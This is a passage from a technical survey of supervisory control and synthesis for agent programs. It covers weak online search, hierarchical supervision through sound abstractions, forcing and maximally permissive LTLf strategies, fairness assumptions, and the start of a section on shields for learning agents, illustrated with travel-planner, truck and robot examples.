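An agent can avoid this dead end by looking further ahead, but the earlier search construct is unsuitable. It takes no account of what the agent may learn on the way, and it refuses every action that leads to a dead end, even one that nobody can prevent. Banihashemi and colleagues replace it with weak online search. The construct takes two programs, the supervised program *S* and the agent's own program *B*. After a run *r*, it considers an action *x* only if both programs can perform it. What it requires next depends on the action:

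- If the agent knows that *x* is controllable, *rx* must be a good run of *S*. The supervised program must still be able to finish.
- Otherwise, *rx* only has to be a good run of *B*. The agent's own program must still be able to finish, whether or not the supervised program can.

The search is in a final configuration when both programs are.

In the example with the forbidden D, the operator produces the supervised program. This program cannot continue after B, so "B" is not a good run, and weak search rules out B at the start. After A, both programs may stop. Only A remains, as the maximally permissive supervisor requires.

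The agent that queries P shows both requirements at work:

| Actions so far | Next action | What weak search checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | query P | The supervised program can finish, for example with "report true, B, D" | permits it |
| query P | report true or report false | The agent's own program can finish after either | permits both |
| query P, report true | A | The operator has already refused A, because U could follow | refuses it |
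| query P, report true | B | The supervised program can finish with D | permits it |
| query P, report false | A | The supervised program can finish with D | permits it |
| query P, report false | B | The operator has already refused B, because U could follow | refuses it |

To permit a query, the search needs to find only one way for the supervised program to finish, even if that way depends on a particular report. If the other report left the program stuck, the search would still permit the query, and then permit that report too. Weak search is therefore safe only if something else ensures that the program can finish after every possible report, as online controllability does.

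Theorem 5 makes the condition explicit. It assumes that the agent and *S* are online situation-determined, that *S* is online controllable with respect to the agent, and that every complete run of *S* is also a complete run of the agent. The rule "anything but D" does not satisfy the last condition by itself, because it allows many runs that the agent cannot perform. A designer has to combine it with the agent's program first. Under these assumptions:

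1. The complete runs under weak search are exactly those of *S*.
2. If *S* has at least one complete run, the partial runs under weak search are exactly the good runs of *S*.
3. If *S* has at least one complete run, weak search is nonblocking.

To see why, suppose the agent followed weak search and reached a run that *S* could no longer finish. Some action must have first made finishing impossible. If the agent knew that this action was controllable, weak search would have ruled it out. If the agent did not know this, weak search checked that the agent's own program could finish after the action, and online controllability then implies that *S* could finish too. So no such action exists. Without online controllability, the second case fails, and Banihashemi and colleagues note that none of the three results holds for specifications in general.

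Theorem 6 applies weak search to the program the operator produces. The agent and the specification must again be online situation-determined, and both must begin with the same controllable action, which a designer can always add. According to the theorem, the resulting partial runs are exactly those of the agent under the maximally permissive supervisor, so the supervised agent never gets stuck.

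The gap in the 2012 theorem undermines this result, because the seller who may find the shelf empty is also an online agent with no unknown facts. For that seller, the operator's program is not online controllable, contrary to the second part of Theorem 2. The program also has a complete run that the maximally permissive supervisor forbids, although Theorem 3 equates the program with that supervisor. Weak search lets the seller accept the order but cannot prevent the seller from discovering that the goods are missing, so it reaches a dead end, contrary to Theorem 6.

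Theorem 5 is unaffected because it assumes controllability. A designer who has checked separately that a supervised program is online controllable can rely on weak search to keep the agent out of its dead ends.

### Outside events that leave no way to finish

All these results count an outside event only if the agent's own program can still finish after it. Suppose a travel agent's program is to ask an airline about a flight, receive the answer "available" or "full", and then book a seat, which is possible only if one is available. The run "ask" is good because the answer may be "available", but "ask, full" is not, because the program has no instruction for a full flight. Online controllability therefore ignores the answer "full", and weak search treats it as something that does not happen. By itself this agent is not nonblocking, because "ask, full" can occur. Under weak search it counts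 as nonblocking, although it still gets stuck whenever it asks about a full flight.

Banihashemi and colleagues assume that no outside event will take the agent off every good run. They acknowledge that one could, but they are interested mainly in sensor reports and external requests, and they leave adversarial events to future work. Later research, such as *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023), considers strategies that complete a program however the environment reacts.

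The assumption is true if the agent's program can finish after every event that may occur. Events don't have to be hostile to violate it. An airline with no free seats is not an adversary, and "full" is an ordinary sensor report, but that answer can leave the travel agent unable to finish. The programmer can prevent this by adding an instruction to report failure if the flight is full. "Ask, full" is then a good run of the agent, and the supervisor has to take it into account. If the specification requires a booking, the supervisor will forbid the agent to ask, since nobody can rule out the answer "full".

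### A travel planner

The largest example in Banihashemi's thesis is a general travel planner that different clients can adapt to their wishes. The planner goes through three stages:

1. It queries hotel and airline web services and selects hotels and flights from those that have replied that they have room. It may do this in any order and as often as it likes, but it queries each service only once.
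2. If it has selected anything, it shows all its selections to the client, who chooses a hotel, a flight, both or neither.
3. It books whatever the client has chosen. If it selected nothing in the first stage, it reports failure instead.

The replies of the web services and the client's choice are outside events that the supervisor cannot forbid. The planner has a way to continue after each of them, so it satisfies the assumption about outside events. (It still has to wait for the client, and nothing in the theory makes the client answer.)

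The first client wants a hotel, but not hotel X. Under the specification, the planner must eventually either propose a hotel or hear from every hotel other than X that it is full, and the planner must never book X.

Suppose the city has three hotels, X, Y and Z, and there are no airlines to consider. The supervisor lets the planner choose the order of its queries. If the planner asks Y first and Y is full, it must ask Z, and it may report failure only if both are full. If Y has a room, asking Z is optional, but the planner must select at least one of Y and Z and show it to the client.

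The client's rule mentions only booking, but the supervisor must also prevent the planner from selecting X. Once the planner has selected X, it will show X to the client, who may choose it, and the program then has to book it. Selection is the last step the supervisor can forbid without leaving the planner stuck. The supervisor still allows the planner to ask X whether it has a room, because asking is harmless, even though it cannot lead to a booking.

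Simply running the planner and the specification together gives the wrong result here. The combined program lets the planner select X, because the client might choose something else, and blocks only the booking. If the client does choose X, the planner cannot book it or do anything else.

Banihashemi obtains the right complete runs by inserting a test between the first and second stages. The planner may proceed only if it has not selected X and has either found the client a hotel or heard that all the others are full. (The printed test checks whether the planner has already proposed a hotel, but it does that only in the second stage, so the condition has to be that it has selected one.) The test alone would not stop the planner from selecting X, after which it could go on querying other services but never pass the test. Lookahead lets the planner find this out before it selects X.

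A second client has a budget and does not want to see a hotel if the room and the flight together would exceed it. The planner learns prices only from the replies. Suppose it has selected a flight and is considering a hotel that would put the total over budget. It could select the hotel and look for a cheaper flight later, but if no airline offers one that is cheap enough, it cannot withdraw the hotel, so it cannot satisfy the rule. The supervisor therefore permits the selection only if the planner already knows of an available flight that keeps the total within the budget. The planner must then select such a flight before it shows the client anything.

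In this case the supervisor's decision depends directly on what the planner knows. The supervisor may forbid a hotel and then permit it after an airline replies, although no price has changed. A supervisor of the 2012 kind, designed for a world in which a cheap flight exists, would permit the hotel from the start.

A travel company can restrict the planner too. In Banihashemi's third specification, a company serving business executives allows queries only to four- and five-star hotels in the city centre. Because the rules are separate from the planner's program, nobody has to rewrite the program for a new client or company. Banihashemi contrasts this with an earlier approach by Sheila McIlraith and Tran Cao Son, which also adapts a general ConGolog program to a user's wishes but writes them into the conditions for the program's actions. That approach does not account for uncontrollable actions,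 and it assumes that the information the agent gathers stays true for a reasonable time.

To serve a particular client of a particular company, Banihashemi combines their specifications and supervises the planner with the result. Rules that are reasonable separately can leave no way to finish when combined. Suppose the client who refuses X uses the company for executives, and hotel Y has only three stars. The company's rule forbids the planner to query Y, so Y can never reply that it is full. The planner can then satisfy the client only by proposing Z. But Z may be full, and then the planner could neither propose a hotel nor report failure, so the supervisor has to forbid it to query Z at all. No run can then be completed, so the maximally permissive supervisor does not let the planner start. The designer could fix this by requiring replies only from the hotels the company allows.

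## Supervising through a simplified model of the agent

When a travel planner books a hotel, it may have to log in, fill in a form, pay and wait for a confirmation. A client who refuses hotel X doesn't care about these steps, but a supervisor that looks ahead through all of them must examine far more sequences than one that considers only whole bookings. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) therefore computes a supervisor for a simplified, high-level model of the agent, then works out which low-level actions to permit, one high-level action at a time. The method is reliable only if the simplified model omits nothing that affects whether the agent can finish or what the supervisor can forbid.

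### From actions to programs

In their example, a truck takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level model contains routes, and the low-level model contains roads. L2 and L3 are places on the way.

| High-level action | Low-level program |
|---|---|
| take route A, from the warehouse to L2 | road i, then road a |
| take route B, from L2 to the café | road b1 or road b2 (b2 only at night) |
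| take route C, from the warehouse to L3 | road i, then road c |
| take route D, from L3 to the café | road d |
| deliver | unload, then get a signature |
| delay, possible only at L3 | bad weather or road maintenance |

A refinement mapping assigns a ConGolog program to each high-level action and a low-level condition to each high-level fluent. For example, the fluent "Delivered" means that the truck has unloaded the shipment and the café has signed for it. A refinement of a high-level action is any complete run of its program. Each program must be situation-determined.

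The supervisor also has to recognise from the low-level actions which high-level action the agent has performed. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore require that

- a complete refinement of one high-level action is never a complete or partial refinement of another,
- nothing can extend a complete refinement into a longer refinement of the same action, and
- every refinement contains at least one low-level action.

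Routes A and C both begin with road i, but the second road shows which route the truck has taken. The agent must also be monitorable, which means that every complete run is a sequence of refinements of high-level actions.

### When the two models correspond

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, give the current form of the definitions. They pair high-level situations with low-level ones, starting with the two initial situations. Every pair must meet three conditions:

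1. The two situations agree on every high-level fluent, as translated by the mapping.
2. If a high-level action is possible in the high-level situation, the agent can carry out at least one refinement of it from the low-level situation, and the resulting situations again form a pair.
3. If the agent can carry out a refinement of a high-level action from the low-level situation, that action is possible in the high-level situation, and the resulting situations again form a pair.

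Such a pairing is called an *m*-bisimulation, where *m* is the mapping. The second condition requires only one workable refinement. For example, Route B is possible during the day because b1 is open, even though b2 is not. The third condition applies to every refinement the agent could carry out.

Each model may fit several possible worlds. The high-level model is a sound abstraction if every world that fits the low-level model has a matching high-level world. It is complete if every world that fits the high-level model has a matching low-level world. With a sound abstraction, a plan that works in every high-level world has a refinement that works in each low-level world. A plan that works in only some high-level worlds may have no refinement. In a variant of the truck example, express shipments cannot use one of the routes. The high-level model does not specify whether the shipment has priority,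 so using that route is consistent with it. The low-level model specifies that the shipment is express, which rules the route out.

### A delivery that only looks possible

Suppose the shipment is ice cream, road b2 is so long that the ice cream melts on the way, and the café signs only for frozen goods. The high-level model does not include temperature. It allows "deliver" whenever the shipment is at its destination, so "route A, route B, deliver" appears to be a complete run.

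At the low level, the truck can finish if it takes b1. If it takes b2, it can unload but cannot get a signature, so it is in a dead end. A supervisor that examines whole low-level runs would forbid b2, but a supervisor that refines one high-level action at a time would permit both roads, because each completes route B.

The bisimulation conditions rule out this model. Because b2 is a complete refinement of route B, the third condition pairs the situation after b2 with the high-level situation after route B. "Deliver" is possible in that high-level situation, so the second condition requires the agent to be able to unload and get a signature after b2. The agent can't, so no *m*-bisimulation exists.

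The designer can add a fluent "frozen" to the high-level model, make it a precondition of "deliver", and split route B into two high-level actions, one for each road, b1 and b2. Adding the fluent without splitting the route would not be enough, because in a sound abstraction all refinements of a high-level action must have the same effect on the high-level fluents, and the ice cream stays frozen on b1 but melts on b2. With both changes, the high-level model shows that b2 leads to a dead end, so the high-level supervisor can forbid it.

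Banihashemi and colleagues prove the general result in their 2024 paper. If the agent can carry out some refinement of a high-level sequence α followed by an action β, then it can carry out a refinement of β after *every* refinement of α. An agent following a high-level plan can therefore choose each refinement separately and never has to backtrack. Control theorists already had a similar requirement for finite automata, the "observer property" in Wonham's hierarchical theory, which Banihashemi explains in her thesis. It ensures that a low-level string can always be continued in the ways its high-level summary can.

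These conditions compare the models only when a high-level action is complete, so they don't rule out the truck getting stuck halfway through one. The local supervisor prevents this where it can by permitting only runs that complete the action. But as with the 2012 supervisor, nothing protects the truck from an uncontrollable event for which its program has no instruction, such as a fallen tree on road a.

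### Actions that the supervisor cannot separate

Two models can correspond in this way and still differ in what a supervisor can forbid. Banihashemi and colleagues show this with three high-level actions, α, β and γ, and the mapping

*m*(α) = a; u₁  *m*(β) = a; u₂  *m*(γ) = b,

where the supervisor can forbid a and b but not u₁ or u₂. For instance, α could be speaking to a customer, which consists of calling her (a) and her answering (u₁). Then β is leaving a message, which consists of calling her (a) and reaching her voicemail (u₂), and γ is sending a letter.

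Suppose the high-level model treats a conversation, a message and a letter as controllable, and the specification allows only the conversation. The high-level supervisor then forbids the message and the letter. But at the low level, the agent has to call the customer before they can speak, and nobody can prevent the call from going to voicemail. The supervisor must either allow the call and risk a message, or forbid the call and rule out the conversation.

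The other classifications are also wrong. If speaking and leaving a message were both uncontrollable, the high-level supervisor could not forbid either, but a low-level supervisor can prevent both by forbidding the call. If only one were uncontrollable, the high-level supervisor could allow only that one, which is impossible at the low level.

Banihashemi and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called local controllability. It must hold after every sequence of completed high-level actions:

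- A set of high-level actions is controllable if and only if some controllable set of low-level runs refines exactly those actions.
- The supervisor can make the agent stop in the high-level model if and only if it can do so in the low-level model.

At the high level, a nonempty set of possible actions is controllable if it includes every uncontrollable action that could happen next. The set containing only "speak to the customer" meets this condition, but its only refinement, "call, answer", is not controllable, because voicemail could follow the call. A designer could fix this by making "call" a separate high-level action, followed by two uncontrollable ones, "answer" and "voicemail".

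The truck satisfies the assumption. At L3 the supervisor can forbid route D in the high-level model and road d in the low-level one. It cannot prevent a delay in either model, so it cannot keep the truck at L3 undisturbed.

### Refining the supervisor one action at a time

The supervisor is given a specification written in high-level terms. For the truck, the specification requires that the shipment eventually arrive and, if it has priority, that it never be delayed. The method has four steps:

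1. Compute the maximally permissive supervisor for the high-level model, as a set *E* of complete high-level runs.
2. If *E* contains the empty run, allow the agent to stop.
3. Collect the first actions of the runs in *E*. Compute the maximally permissive supervisor for one high-level action, with the rule that the agent must complete a refinement of one of those first actions.
4. When the agent has completed a refinement, identify the high-level action it has performed. Replace *E* with what remains of the runs that began with that action, and return to the second step.

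The priority shipment in this example travels at night and is no longer ice cream. The high-level supervisor forbids route C because it leads to L3, where nobody can prevent a delay, so only "route A, route B, deliver" remains. The local supervisor therefore lets the truck take road i and then forbids road c. Later it permits both b1 and b2, so the truck has two complete low-level runs. A supervisor that worked only with roads would also have to look beyond road c to discover the possible delay.

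By Theorem 6.1 of the 2018 paper, this method gives exactly the same complete runs as the maximally permissive supervisor computed directly at the low level, provided that the models are *m*-bisimilar, the supervisor can recognise completed actions, and local controllability holds. The proof relies on controllability carrying over in both directions. Every controllable set of high-level runs has a controllable set of refinements, so a low-level supervisor can achieve everything that the high-level one allows. Conversely, if a set of low-level runs is controllable, so is the set of high-level runs it refines, so the low-level supervisor can't achieve any high-level run that the high-level one has ruled out.

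In her thesis, Banihashemi proves these results only for high-level runs whose length has a fixed upper limit, and leaves the unlimited case to future work. The 2018 paper states the theorems without that limit. The error in the 2012 operator does not affect these theorems because they define the supervisor as a set of runs. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest using the operator with search instead, but this would bring the error back for some agents.

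The saving grows with the length of the task. A high-level run of ten actions, each with three refinements, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, low-level versions. A supervisor that refines one action at a time examines only three refinements at each step, or 30 in all. The designer still has to compute the high-level supervisor first. Methods for finite automata can do this if the high-level model has finitely many states, but the computer must also be able to work out the refinements of each action.

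The conditions on the two models do not depend on the specification, so a designer can prove them once for all clients. But each client's rules must be stated in high-level terms. For example, a client cannot forbid road b2 if the high-level model contains only routes. Banihashemi and colleagues leave rules about low-level actions to future work. They also leave open how to extend the method to agents that learn facts while they act. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* extends the underlying framework to actions whose outcomes depend on the environment.

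### Checking an abstraction automatically

The 2024 paper by Banihashemi and colleagues gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a sound abstraction, all of which a designer can check in the low-level model:

- The initial facts of the high-level model must be true there after translation.
- After any sequence of refinements, the translated precondition of each high-level action must hold exactly when the agent can carry out some refinement of that action.
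- Every refinement must change the translated fluents as the high-level model predicts.

The ice cream shipment fails the second condition, because after b2 it is at its destination but the agent can't complete the delivery. Local controllability needs a separate proof, and in 2018 Banihashemi and colleagues left a method for verifying it to future work.

Researchers in generalized planning, which looks for one plan that solves many similar problems, have automated part of this work. In *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022) used a variant of the definitions with two one-way relations in place of the bisimulation. They derived a condition in first-order logic that guarantees soundness and checked it with the automated solver Z3. Their system verified the abstractions for all seven test domains in seconds. The condition is sufficient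 but not necessary, so a failed check would not prove an abstraction unsound.

Later work constructs the high-level model as well. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction (2024)* extends the framework of Banihashemi and colleagues with a high-level language that includes integer arithmetic, so the high-level model can include counts of objects. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning (2025)* presents a method that replaces interchangeable objects with numeric variables. Its proof of soundness and completeness covers only domains in which no action can be split into independent parts and each action changes any numeric variable by at most one.

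Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, to write the high-level models. They gave it a detailed planning domain, a problem in that domain and a plain-English statement of the abstraction's purpose. It made almost no errors when it only had to leave out a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more errors when merging alternative actions, still more when merging sequences of actions, and the most when merging alternative sequences. It was also better at simplifying actions than at simplifying the associated fluents, the properties that actions can change.

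The researchers checked the results with a planner, a plan validator and human experts. They did not ask GPT-4o for a refinement mapping or formally verify that its abstractions were sound, although they proposed a formal definition of the task that could allow automatic verification. A plan validator tests only whether a plan works in the domain it is given. Given the high-level model of the ice cream delivery, the validator will accept "route A, route B, deliver", whichever road the truck then takes.

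## From possible completion to guaranteed completion

A nonblocking supervisor keeps the agent able to finish, but the agent may still never finish. A coffee machine, for example, is idle until a customer presses its button. It then grinds beans, brews, delivers a cup and returns to idle, its only final state. Its supervisor allows two recipes: one grinding step followed by two brewing steps, or two grinding steps followed by three brewing steps. The supervisor can forbid grinding, brewing and delivery, but it can't stop anyone from pressing the button. Pressing it while the machine is working has no effect but still counts as an action.

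From every point in either recipe, the machine can complete the remaining steps and deliver the coffee, so the supervision is nonblocking. But the supervisor also allows a run in which somebody keeps pressing the button and the machine never takes its next step. In that run the machine never delivers the coffee, although it could still do so from every point.

Computation tree logic, a notation for branching futures, expresses the difference in one letter:

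nonblocking: AG EF final

guaranteed completion: AG AF final

Under nonblocking supervision, from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a final state. If completion is guaranteed, every continuation does. In temporal logic, the first condition is written AG EF final and the second AG AF final, where A means "on every continuation", E "on some continuation", G "at every point" and F "at some point". An agent that can either loop or exit at every step is never blocked, but it may loop forever.

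### Why nonblocking is not a property of single runs

A safety rule applies to each run separately, as does the requirement that every run reach a final state, but the nonblocking requirement does not. Suppose one agent can loop or exit at every step, while another can only loop. Only the first is nonblocking, yet both can loop forever. If nonblocking were a condition on single runs, the endless loop would have to satisfy it because it is a run of the first agent. The second agent, whose only run is that loop, would then be nonblocking too.

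An agent can therefore be nonblocking because of exits that it never takes. If a supervisor removes some of the agent's runs but always leaves it an action, every condition that held for all the original runs still holds for the remaining ones. But the agent may no longer be nonblocking, because the supervisor may have removed the exits.

### Supervisors and controllers

Reactive synthesis is the branch of computer science that deals with guaranteed completion. The logician Alonzo Church posed its central problem in 1957, that of constructing a controller that satisfies a given specification whatever inputs arrive. Unlike a supervisor, a controller chooses the actions itself.

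A specification that looks harmless may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a coffee machine must respond to every press of the button by grinding in that step and the next, then brewing without grinding for three steps. If a customer presses the button in steps 1 and 2, the first press requires brewing without grinding in step 3, but the second requires grinding in that step, so no controller can satisfy both. The designer can let the machine finish one cup before it starts the next, or assume that nobody presses the button while the machine is running. That assumption is justified only if something about the machine makes it true.

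Nonblocking supervision can be translated into a problem of this kind. At each state of the agent, a strategy selects which controllable actions to allow. The environment then performs one of these or any possible uncontrollable action. The strategy must ensure AG EF final. For an agent with *n* states and *m* controllable actions, the translated problem has on the order of *n*(*m* + 2) states, so the translation takes little computation. The maximally permissive supervisor corresponds exactly to the maximally permissive strategy. *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* extends the comparison to systems that run forever and identifies conditions under which the methods of one field solve the problems of the other.

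### Why a requirement to finish has no most permissive strategy

Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms, and nobody controls which. It keeps moving until it leaves the building, and from either room it can go to the other room or leave. One strategy forbids it to go from the left room to the right, and another forbids it to go from the right room to the left. Either strategy ensures that the robot leaves, since it can change rooms at most once. But a strategy that permits every move allowed by at least one of them forbids nothing, so the robot can go back and forth forever.

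If the robot only has to remain able to leave, the two strategies can be combined safely, because both rooms still have an exit. This is why the union of acceptable solutions in Ramadge and Wonham's theory is also acceptable. Permitting more actions never removes a path to a final state, but it can let an agent avoid final states forever.

Some more permissive strategies still make the robot leave. One could allow ten changes of room, another eleven, and so on, each allowing more than the one before. The only strategy that allows everything any of them allows is the one that forbids nothing. The canonical guard of Alechina and colleagues can fail for the same reason when a norm requires something to happen eventually.

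### When the environment chooses the outcome

In the agent programs described so far, each action has a fixed effect, and anything the agent doesn't control is a separate event. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* instead uses an account that De Giacomo and Lespérance published in 2021, in which the agent chooses an action and the environment's reaction then determines the outcome. Whenever the agent can begin an action, at least one reaction must be possible, so the environment cannot block the agent by failing to respond. The agent can make the choices a program leaves open in whatever way helps it finish, but the environment's reactions may be as unhelpful as possible.

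In the paper's example, a car has to get from location 11 to location 13. The short route goes through 12. A longer one goes through 21, 31 and 22, and other roads connect 12 with 21 and 22. A tyre may go flat on any drive, and the car then needs a spare to continue. There are spares at 21, 22 and 31, but not at 11 or 12.

Driving through 12 is a weak plan, one that succeeds if the environment cooperates. If the tyre goes flat on the way to 12, the car is in a dead end. A strong plan, or forcing strategy, succeeds whatever the environment does. Here the car can take the longer route and repair the tyre whenever it is flat, which takes four drives and at most three repairs. A flat on arrival at 13 no longer matters. (The strategy printed in the paper drives only to locations with a spare, and 13 has none, so the car would wait at 22 forever. The rule needs an exception for the destination.)

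A nonblocking supervisor would forbid every drive to 11 or 12, because nobody can prevent a flat tire there. It would permit all other drives and repairs, but would let the car wait or drive between 21 and 31 forever. A forcing strategy rules out such delays by specifying the agent's next action.

Formally, a strategy *f* assigns to each situation an action or the instruction to stop. The predicate AgtCanForceBy(Goal, *s*, *f*) holds if *s* belongs to the smallest set *P* of situations that satisfies two rules:

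1. If *f* says to stop in a situation where the goal holds, that situation is in *P*.
2. If *f* prescribes an action that the agent can perform, and every possible reaction leads to a situation in *P*, the present situation is in *P*.

When the agent is given a program instead of a goal, it may stop only where the program may stop, and each of its actions must be a step of the remaining program. The agent can force completion if the predicate holds for some strategy.

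The paper assumes for simplicity that repairs always succeed. Suppose instead that a repair can fail and leave the tyre flat, but can be retried any number of times. Under the nonblocking supervisor, a car at 22 with a flat tyre can still finish with one successful repair and one drive. A failed repair leaves the car in the same state, from which it can still finish, so the state passes the nonblocking test.

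It fails the forcing test because the second rule puts this situation in *P* only if the strategy has an action after which every reaction leads to a situation already in *P*. Waiting leaves the tyre flat, and so does a failed repair. The situation after one failure would be in *P* only if the situation after the next failure were, and so on indefinitely. Since *P* is the smallest set that satisfies the rules, it contains none of these situations. A larger set could contain them all, each justified by the next, but then a car whose repairs failed forever would count as having forced its arrival.

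| Position of the car | Can it still reach 13? | Can it force arrival if repairs always succeed? | Can it force arrival if repairs can fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, flat tyre | no | no | no |
| 11, sound tyre | yes | yes | no |
| 22, flat tyre | yes | yes | no |
| 22, sound tyre | yes | yes | yes |

### Describing every strategy that finishes the task

A forcing strategy usually prescribes one action at a time, which leaves the agent no freedom. In *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2022), Zhu and De Giacomo looked for a way to describe all the forcing strategies for a task at once. They write tasks in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs, because an agent generally completes one task and then starts another. At each step the environment moves and the agent responds. A nondeterministic strategy gives the agent a set of responses to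 choose from.

A single nondeterministic strategy is provably not enough, even for the task "eventually *b*", where the agent can do *b* at any time. Any such strategy either lets the agent wait forever or excludes some longer delay that would still end in *b*.

Two nondeterministic strategies and a rule for switching between them are enough. Zhu and De Giacomo first compute the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can force completion. They start with the goal states and, in each round, add the states from which the agent can always respond to reach one already in the region. A state's distance from the goal is the number of the round in which it was added.

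The car shows how this works if repairs always succeed. Because the agent moves before the environment in that example, the distances count the agent's actions in the worst case:

| Location | Distance with a sound tyre | Distance with a flat tyre |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 | 3 | 4 |
| 21 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | outside the region |

The deferring strategy permits every action that is sure to keep the agent in the winning region. At 31 with a sound tyre, the car may wait, go back to 21 or drive on to 22. The non-deferring strategy permits only actions that reduce the distance, so at 31 the car must drive on to 22. Zhu and De Giacomo prove that the forcing strategies are exactly those that follow the deferring strategy and, in every run, eventually switch permanently to the non-deferring one.

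A supervisor can enforce the deferring strategy by forbidding every action that might take the agent out of the winning region. It can't enforce the eventual switch without a deadline, because it can never tell from a finite run that the agent has waited too long. A designer can set one. If the supervisor permits only non-deferring actions after the hundredth step, the car arrives within 107 steps, provided it keeps acting. However, this deadline excludes every strategy that would have switched later.

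*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) notes that LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length. Computing all the strategies adds little time. Standard tools already produce the non-deferring strategy while they check whether the task is possible, and the deferring strategy takes only a few more logical operations. Zhu and De Giacomo compared the two computations on 391 benchmark problems that have a solution and that their tool could solve within five minutes. Computing all the strategies took only slightly longer than computing one. This selection leaves out the hardest problems, so the comparison measures the added time but not how far the method scales.

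### Duties and rights

Freedom during a task is useful to an agent that might also do something else. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022) divides tasks into duties, which the agent must complete, and rights, which it may choose to complete. A strategy is right-aware if it completes the duty whatever the environment does and if, at every step along the way, the agent still has a strategy that would complete both the duty and the right.

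Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular hallway. Its duty is to clean room A and come out again, and its right is to charge its battery fully. It can reach the room in either direction, but only if it goes past the charging station will it have enough power after cleaning to get back there. Both directions fulfil the duty, but only that one maintains the right.

To find a right-aware strategy, Zhu and De Giacomo compute the winning region for the duty and the right together, then look for a strategy that completes the duty without leaving this region. They also compute a nondeterministic strategy for completing both the duty and the right, which the robot can adopt whenever it decides to charge. Computing the region takes doubly exponential time, but extracting the strategies from it takes linear time.

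The robot may put off charging forever, just as an agent under a nonblocking supervisor may put off finishing. But the robot must be able to force a full charge however the environment behaves, which is a stronger requirement than a full charge being possible.

New duties can undermine an existing right. If somebody asks the robot to clean room B as well, a route that left enough power after room A may not leave enough after both rooms. The robot then needs a new winning region. The old duty and right still apply to the whole run, including what the robot has already done, but the new ones apply only to what happens after they arrive.

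Sometimes no strategy can force completion, as with the car whose repairs can fail. For such cases, *Symbolic LTLf best-effort synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) requires the agent at least to avoid strategies that would prevent it from fulfilling its task. A car at 22 whose repair has failed should therefore try again instead of waiting with a flat tyre.

A task may also have several objectives that no strategy can guarantee together. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to achieve as many as possible. Suppose a robot should clean rooms A, B and C. Room A is always open, but the caretaker unlocks only one of B and C each day. Max-guarantee synthesis commits the robot in advance to a maximal set of objectives it can guarantee, which here is only cleaning room A. Max-observation synthesis counts what the robot achieves in each run, so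 the robot would clean A and whichever other room it finds open. An incremental version also adopts stronger guarantees as they become available during a run. In the paper's experiments, all the variants solved a large fraction of the benchmark problems within the time limit.

### Fairness and probability

An agent that can always finish will certainly do so if it and its environment don't avoid the way out forever. Suppose that the agent and its supervisor together have finitely many states, that the supervision is nonblocking, and that the system keeps acting until it finishes. Either of these assumptions is then enough:

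- *Strong fairness.* If the system is in some state infinitely often, it takes every action available there infinitely often.
- *A minimum probability.* In every state, whatever has happened before, each available action has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is greater than zero.

"Available" means possible and permitted, and the actions include the environment's reactions.

A run that never finished would visit some state infinitely often. Some path leads from that state to a final state. By fairness, the system takes the first step of this path infinitely often, so it also visits the next state infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each further step, so the system would reach the final state after all.

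For the argument from probability, let *d* be the greatest number of steps that any reachable state needs on its shortest path to a final state. From any state, the system follows such a path with a probability of at least *p*ᵈ. The probability that it is still unfinished after *kd* steps is therefore at most

(1 − *p*ᵈ)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as *k* grows. If each repair of the tyre succeeds with probability one half, for example, ten failures in a row happen less than once in a thousand times. An endless series of failures remains conceivable, but its probability is zero.

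A weaker kind of fairness requires an action to happen eventually only if it stays available without interruption. This isn't enough. A car that drives back and forth between 21 and 31 can take the road to 22 only when it is at 31. Since the road isn't continuously available, weak fairness allows the car never to take it.

The minimum probability matters too. Suppose an agent finishes at its first step with probability 1/4, at its second with probability 1/9 if it is still running, then 1/16, and so on. It can finish at every step, but it has a probability of 1/2 of never finishing. A fixed minimum is not enough if the number of states is infinite. Suppose a clerk may go home once no letters are left on the desk. The clerk starts with one letter, and at each step the pile grows by one with probability 2/3 and shrinks by one with probability 1/3. The clerk can always finish, but has only a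 probability of 1/2 of ever going home.

An agent that is certain to finish can still take a very long time. If it must take ten correct steps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, and starts again after every mistake, it needs about eleven billion steps on average.

A designer has to assume more when the agent chooses its own actions than when it follows a plan. Planning researchers call a plan strong cyclic if the goal remains reachable from every state the plan can lead to. A car that takes the long route and repeats each failed repair follows such a plan. It will arrive if the repairs are fair, because the plan determines everything else. If a supervised car chooses its own route, its choices must be fair as well. Otherwise it might never leave the road between 21 and 31, even if every repair succeeds.

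Fairness is a reasonable assumption about dice or a worn valve, but not about an opponent who wants the agent to fail. Observation also cannot refute it, because a thousand failed repairs in a row do not rule out success on the next attempt. A designer who knows enough about the environment can instead assume a limit on consecutive failures. If a repair never fails more than three times in a row, the car can guarantee its arrival with at most four drives and twelve repair attempts. A fourth consecutive failure would show that the assumption was wrong.

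## Shields and safety filters for learning agents

A fairness assumption describes how an agent chooses its actions in the long run, but a learning agent keeps changing how it chooses. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Early in training it tries almost anything, including actions that would wreck a real machine. A shield is a runtime component that removes or replaces unsafe actions during training and afterwards. Most shields enforce only safety and leave finishing the task to the learner.

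### Staying safe forever

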